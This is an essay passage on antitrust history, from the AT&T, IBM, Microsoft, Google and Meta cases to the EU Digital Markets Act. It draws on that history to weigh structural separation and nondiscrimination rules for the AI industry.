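The economists Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer measured the effect of the free licenses in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020). The decree covered 7,820 patents, including those on the transistor. Watzinger and colleagues compared how often later patents cited these patents and similar ones owned by other companies. Other companies' citations to AT&T's patents rose by about 17 percent in the first five years, relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

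Nearly all of this new work was outside telephone equipment. Western Electric still supplied AT&T's own phone companies, so an inventor with a free license and a better switchboard had almost nobody to sell it to. The free licenses helped inventors in other industries but did not open the telephone equipment market that AT&T controlled.

AT&T's long-distance rivals had a similar problem. MCI built its own microwave links between cities, but its customers could reach most people only through AT&T's local lines, and AT&T restricted those connections. MCI sued in 1974, and a jury awarded it $1.8 billion in 1980, although an appeals court later threw out the amount.

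The government sued the same year as MCI and got a much bigger change. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local phone companies, which became seven regional firms. Because these firms no longer belonged to a long-distance seller, they had little reason to favor one seller over another. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to about half by the mid-1990s. Watzinger and Schnitzer later found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by roughly a fifth after the breakup.

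The seven regional firms were still local monopolies, and Judge Harold Greene supervised the settlement until Congress replaced it in 1996. Several of the firms then merged with each other. One bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name.

### IBM

In the late 1960s, IBM had about 70 percent of the American market for mainframes, the large computers that banks, airlines and government offices used. Switching from IBM to another maker was expensive because programs written for IBM's machines usually would not run on anyone else's.

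Rivals could undercut IBM on accessories such as disk drives, and several sued it. One of them, Control Data, settled in 1973. IBM sold it a data-processing subsidiary on favorable terms. In exchange, Control Data destroyed a computerized index of IBM's documents that had come out of its lawsuit and that government lawyers had been relying on for evidence.

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969, at the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, and the case went to trial in 1975. The trial was still going in January 1982, when William Baxter, Ronald Reagan's antitrust chief, dropped the case as "without merit". He announced the AT&T settlement the same day. The legal scholar Robert Bork called the IBM case the antitrust division's Vietnam.

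By then, small computers were starting to do work that had once needed a mainframe. IBM brought out its own personal computer in 1981, with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers copied the machine, and Intel and Microsoft sold the same parts to all of them. In 1993 IBM lost $8.1 billion.

People still argue about whether the lawsuit helped IBM's rivals overtake it. In June 1969, five months after the government sued, IBM announced that it would charge separately for software it had been including with its computers, which let independent software companies compete with it on price. The legal scholar Tim Wu also thinks the threat of a breakup made IBM less likely to buy Microsoft or to stop it from selling the same operating system to others.

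Skeptics reply that IBM was already considering separate prices because its software costs were soaring, and that it bought parts for its personal computer from outsiders to get the machine out within a year. The argument that the suit led IBM to price software separately seems stronger to me than the argument that it helped Microsoft, because the pricing change came so soon after the suit. But even if both arguments are right, the suit had these effects through the threat that IBM would lose, since the government never won the case.

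### Microsoft

In the 1990s, Microsoft's Windows ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers. Developers wrote programs for Windows because nearly everyone had it, and people bought Windows because it ran the programs. Netscape's web browser threatened Windows' dominance because a program that ran inside a browser could work on any operating system.

Microsoft built its own free browser into Windows and used contracts to keep PC makers and internet providers from promoting Netscape's. Netscape complained to the Justice Department, but it was losing users quickly, and it agreed to sell itself to AOL in November 1998, a month after the antitrust trial began.

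Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft split into two companies, one for Windows and one for its other products. In 2001, the D.C. Circuit upheld his finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly but reversed the breakup. Jackson had held no hearing on the remedy and had talked to reporters about the case. The appeals court also told the trial court to check whether Microsoft's misconduct had contributed enough to its continued dominance to justify a breakup. Jackson had not accepted that Microsoft would have lost its position without the misconduct, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in the Google case.

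The new Bush administration stopped asking for a breakup and settled. Under the consent decree, PC makers could install and promote rivals' programs, and Microsoft had to disclose technical details that outside software needed to work well with Windows. A committee of three experts with access to Microsoft's source code checked the company's compliance. Microsoft was so slow to produce usable documentation that the court extended parts of the decree twice, and the decree did not end until 2011.

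Netscape never recovered, but many people credit the case with giving Google a chance to grow. Google was founded four months after the government sued. By 2002, Microsoft's browser had more than 90 percent of the market. Microsoft could have used the browser to steer people toward its own search engine, but it had reason to hold back because government experts were reading its code. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted Microsoft and caused it to lose the market for phone operating systems.

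The decree itself did nothing specific for search engines. In 2006, Google complained that a new version of Microsoft's browser would send searches to Microsoft by default. The Justice Department decided not to act because users could easily change the setting. A year earlier, Google had begun paying Apple to be the only default search engine in Apple's browser. If the Microsoft case helped Google, it probably did so by making Microsoft's managers cautious, which is difficult to measure.

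### How Google kept its lead in search

Google handled 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020. Microsoft's Bing, in second place, had 6 percent. Anyone could switch to Bing in a minute for free, so search is a useful test of how well the ability to switch easily constrains a company.

Few people switched search engines, because most use whichever one comes with their phone or browser, and many don't know they can change it. By 2021, Google was paying Apple, Samsung, wireless carriers and others $26.3 billion a year to be the default, almost four times its other search costs combined. In 2009 and 2012, Apple asked for more freedom to offer other search engines, but Google said it would share revenue only if it remained the exclusive default.

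Google could outbid its rivals because it earned more from each search. It gave Apple 36 percent of the advertising revenue from searches in Apple's browser. If a batch of searches earned Google $100 and would earn a rival $50, the rival would have to give Apple 72 percent of its revenue to match Google's $36. A rival that would earn only $30 could not match Google even by giving Apple everything. An Apple executive testified that no price Microsoft could offer would persuade Apple to switch.

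Defaults also gave Google more data. A search engine learns from what people type and which results they click, and Google trained one of its ranking systems on 13 months of this data. Bing would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much. Neeva, a subscription search engine founded by a former Google executive, built its own index and could answer 60 percent of queries without outside help. It closed within four years because it could not reach enough users.

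The Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and a second group of states followed in December. The lawsuits uncovered the terms of Google's contracts, but the government did not get all the evidence it wanted. Google had systematically destroyed employees' internal messages, and kept doing so for years after it was legally required to keep them. Judge Amit Mehta criticized this but did not punish Google for it.

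According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google* (2025), the trial began in September 2023 and lasted nine weeks. In August 2024, Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and in the text ads shown with search results. The default contracts covered about half of all American searches, kept rivals from collecting data and discouraged investors from backing those rivals. He also acknowledged that Google had the best search engine. Google's lawyers rely on this and say that Apple chose Google "fair and square", as MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* reports.

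### What Google has to change

The government wanted Google to sell its web browser, Chrome, and to stop paying to be the default search engine. Judge Mehta refused both requests in September 2025, after a 15-day hearing. He wrote in *United States v. Google LLC* (Mehta, 2025) that Google had not used Chrome to impose its illegal restrictions. He also thought banning the payments could badly hurt the companies that receive them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, gets most of its income from Google.

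The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) restricts Google's contracts. Google can still pay to be the default, but each deal must end within a year and leave partners free to promote rival search engines and AI products. Google can't require phone makers to install its search app as a condition of getting its app store. It also can't pay Apple only on the condition that Google is the default everywhere, so Apple could choose Google for normal browsing and another company for private browsing.

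Google must also share data, but not its algorithms, with companies that qualify as competitors, and it supplies the data at marginal cost. These companies get a one-time list of the web pages in Google's index, with details such as when Google last visited each page and how likely the page is to be spam. At least twice during the judgment's six-year term, they also get privacy-protected data on searches and clicks that Google uses for two of its ranking systems.

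Building a search engine takes years, so Google has to let qualified competitors use its search results and text advertisements in the meantime, an arrangement called syndication. A small search engine could send a user's question to Google and show the answers on its own page. Each license lasts five years. In the first year, a competitor can get Google's results for up to 40 percent of its American queries. The limit falls after that to push competitors to build their own technology.

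A five-member technical committee oversees all this at Google's expense. The Justice Department, the other group of states and Google each choose one member, and those members pick the other two. The committee can question Google's staff, copy documents and study its source code, but its members can't discuss their work in public.

The 1956 decree suggests this remedy may not be enough. AT&T's free patents did little for its direct rivals because AT&T still controlled who bought telephone equipment. Google's rivals will get some of its data, but Google can still buy the default position on most phones. Mehta acknowledged that distributors would have a reason to stay with Google because it can pay more, and said he might reconsider a ban on payments if competition doesn't recover.

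Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, expects the contract limits to achieve little for this reason, but thinks data sharing and syndication could support several smaller search engines with different business models. A competitor of Google partly funded the research behind the article. Shortly after the final judgment, Apple agreed to pay Google to use the Gemini AI model in its voice assistant, Siri.

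Google has also avoided a breakup in a second case, over the tools that websites and advertisers use to trade advertising space. A judge found Google liable in April 2025 but declined to make it sell that business, in an order made public in September 2026. Vaheesan (2026) complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that two judges have now found that Google broke the law but left it with its "competitive weapons". Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group that backed the government in both cases.

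### Whether AI companies can have Google's data

The court's record on whether Google had broken the law closed in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the hearing on remedies, tens of millions of people were asking chatbots questions they would once have typed into Google. Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", and he wanted to keep Google from repeating its tactics in the generative AI market.

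Mehta therefore let AI companies qualify for data sharing and syndication if one of their product's main functions is answering questions on a wide range of subjects. They must also meet security standards, pose no risk to national security, and have a plan to compete in search or search advertising. They have to show every year that they still meet these conditions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among companies that should have no trouble renewing their status.

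Google wants AI companies excluded, arguing that their products did not exist during the period the lawsuit covered and that they are already succeeding without Google's help. The Justice Department answers that Google itself proposed applying the contract limits to AI products and never explained why the other remedies should be different. The department also points out that Microsoft had to share technical information with makers of server software, even though the court had not found that Microsoft broke the law by withholding it.

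The government's legal argument is good, but Google has a point about who will benefit, because a remedy meant to weaken one dominant company could strengthen another. OpenAI calculated that it had about 85 percent of the American chatbot market in December 2024, compared with 7 percent for Google's Gemini.

How AI companies may use Google's results is also uncertain. Chatbots often answer questions about recent events by searching the web and basing their replies on the results, which engineers call grounding. According to *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026), the technical committee told Mehta in November 2026 that AI companies could receive Google's results but be blocked from using them for grounding. If Mehta adopts that restriction, ChatGPT could presumably show users Google's links, but its model could not read them to write an answer.

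### The appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google wants the D.C. Circuit to overturn the finding that it broke the law, or at least to cancel the data-sharing and syndication requirements. The government and the states want a ban on payments for defaults, but they have not appealed the decision to let Google keep Chrome.

The government mainly argues that a judge must first work out which remedies would restore competition, and can consider harm to other businesses only when choosing among those. It relies on a 1961 Supreme Court case against the chemical company DuPont. Mehta rejected the payment ban because it might hurt companies like Mozilla, without deciding whether the remaining remedies would work. The states warn that Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Dreid (2026) reports in *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From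 Paying To Be Default*.

The DOJ and Google asked the D.C. Circuit to hear oral argument in their search appeal as early as December 9, 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The court has instead scheduled it for January 2027 (Perlman, 2026, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*).

Google's rivals are still waiting for the data it was ordered to share. The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026, but the technical committee first had to work out licenses, privacy safeguards and the test for who qualifies. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the data sharing during the appeal, partly because the sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). At the end of October, six years after the lawsuit was filed, he complained that the preparations were dragging on (Koenig,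 *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

### Meta

Meta, then called Facebook, bought the photo-sharing app Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. Mark Zuckerberg had written in a 2008 email that "it is better to buy than compete". The FTC reviewed the Instagram purchase and allowed it. In December 2020, the FTC sued, alleging that Meta had maintained a monopoly by buying the competitors it feared.

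In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The statute the FTC used lets it sue a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so he required proof that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the ruling. The FTC had defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family. By 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They mostly watched videos from strangers, which they could also do on TikTok and YouTube. Particle.news' *FTC Appeals Dismissal of Meta Antitrust Case Over Instagram and WhatsApp* gives the same reasons.

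The FTC appealed in January 2026. It argues that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta was a monopolist when the agency sued (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*). Under Boasberg's approach, if a company dominates a market for eight years and a case takes five, the government can win only if it sues within the first three. But if new rivals have ended Meta's dominance, it is hard to see what selling Instagram now would fix.

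New rivals have not fixed every problem. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its apps were for children. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had been hooked on social media apps since childhood, with damages of $6 million. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta and TikTok face trials in Washington, DC in 2027 over harm to young people, according to MLex's *Meta, TikTok set for back-to-back DC trials in 2027*.

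The companies that helped Meta win its antitrust case thus faced the same accusations about children. They compete for teenagers' time, so a company that made its app easier to put down would lose users to the others. Parents could take away a phone, but the companies behind rival apps also wanted their children to keep scrolling. Juries held companies liable where competition had failed to restrain them, although the verdicts came many years after the apps became popular.

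### Europe's rules for gatekeepers

The European Union chose to set rules in advance rather than rely on lawsuits like these. Its Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022, applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it has at least €7.5 billion in annual European revenue or a market value of at least €75 billion, and one of its services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company is a monopolist or has harmed anyone.

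In September 2023, the European Commission named Google, Meta, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as gatekeepers, and the first companies had to comply by March 2024. Meta has to let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp, so that people can leave WhatsApp without losing touch with friends who still use it. The FTC wanted a court to undo Meta's purchase of WhatsApp, whereas the European rule makes it easier to leave WhatsApp whoever owns it.

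The act also requires Google to share search data. The Commission found that Google had offered data with too little detail and on restrictive terms, and opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what Google had to do, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Six months later, it ordered Google to supply specified data on searches, clicks and rankings. AI chatbots with a search function can also get this data, according to Southern's *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (2026). Google must also give rival AI assistants access to Android features that Gemini uses, such as voice activation.

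This is faster than an American antitrust case, but still slow. Google has challenged both orders in court and asked for them to be paused while the case continues. If the orders survive, it has to start sharing data by January 2027 and change Android by July 2027, according to Cybernews' *Google takes EU to court over data access*. Those dates are almost three years and more than three years after the original deadline to comply. Sharma thinks the act initially gave Google too much say over how to comply, and prefers the American arrangement, in which the government and the technical committee take the lead.

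The fines have also been modest. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €890 million for two other violations. The act allows fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue, but Google's revenue is more than $400 billion a year, so it takes in €890 million in about a day.

### What AI regulators could borrow

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, also think rules set in advance work better than antitrust lawsuits. They divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models, and applications. They reject the idea that AI moves too fast to regulate, because they consider the industry's basic structure fairly stable. They argue that waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves.

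They are right about the lower layers, because a few companies have controlled advanced chips and cloud computing for years. The model layer is less settled, since businesses shifted between OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI in 2026.

Two of their proposals resemble what happened to AT&T. Structural separation would stop a company from owning a layer that its competitors depend on while competing with them in another. Nondiscrimination would let it do both but require it to treat its competitors fairly. Google, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic while selling Gemini in competition with Claude, much as AT&T controlled the local lines that its competitor MCI needed.

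Nondiscrimination may not be enough, because a cloud company can squeeze rivals while charging everyone the same price. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service that needs $40 of computing, and a cloud company raises the price of that computing to $60 for everyone, including its own AI division. An independent AI company's margin falls from $60 to $40. The AI division's margin also falls to $40, but the extra $20 goes to its parent, so the group still makes $60. To prevent this, regulators would have to either limit the price as well, which requires them to know what computing costs, or separate the two businesses.

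Separation could make access to computing power fairer but leave one fewer strong AI developer. Google's other businesses pay for its AI research, and a Google AI company without them might struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Applying nondiscrimination to the models themselves would cause a different problem. A phone company generally has to carry a call whatever the caller plans to say. If AI companies had the same duty, Anthropic might have had to sell Claude to the Pentagon for all lawful uses, and any developer would find it harder to turn away a customer who seemed dangerous. The rule would need an exception for safety, and because a company could abuse that exception to shut out a competitor, someone outside the company would have to check its reasons.

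### Where the comparison fails

Each of the older cases was about one dominant company. A monopolization case requires a monopolist, and no AI developer clearly is one. Most of the conduct that worries people about AI, from surveillance to escaped agents, would be just as harmful if ten companies of equal size did it.

The standard remedy of sharing technology is also riskier with AI. When others got access to AT&T's patents in 1956, the worst AT&T faced was losing some business. Sharing Google's search data raises privacy problems, but the data can't be used to break into a power company. If a court made an AI company hand over a powerful model, its rivals, and anyone who stole the model from them, would gain any hacking or biology capabilities it had.

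The biggest difference between AI and these earlier markets is how fast AI changes. The Google search case took more than five years from lawsuit to remedies, and Judge Mehta called it "astonishing" how quickly billions of dollars had flowed into AI, according to Gulf Times' *Google ruling shows how tech can outpace antitrust enforcement*. The time horizons that METR measures for AI models have been doubling about every 3.6 months. Even at half that pace, they would double nearly nine times during a case as long as Google's, a more than 400-fold increase. A remedy designed for the models in the original complaint would be outdated by the time it took effect.

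Fast market change sometimes weakens a dominant company as regulation is meant to, which happened with IBM and perhaps with Meta. But in IBM's case this took more than a decade and replaced one dominant company with another. It also doesn't help people who have already been harmed.

Competition authorities can act faster when they issue temporary orders before finishing an investigation. In October 2025, Meta announced that from January 15, 2026, AI companies could no longer offer their chatbots through WhatsApp's tools for businesses, though its own chatbot, Meta AI, would stay. On December 24, about ten weeks after the announcement and three weeks before the ban was due to start, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it investigated.
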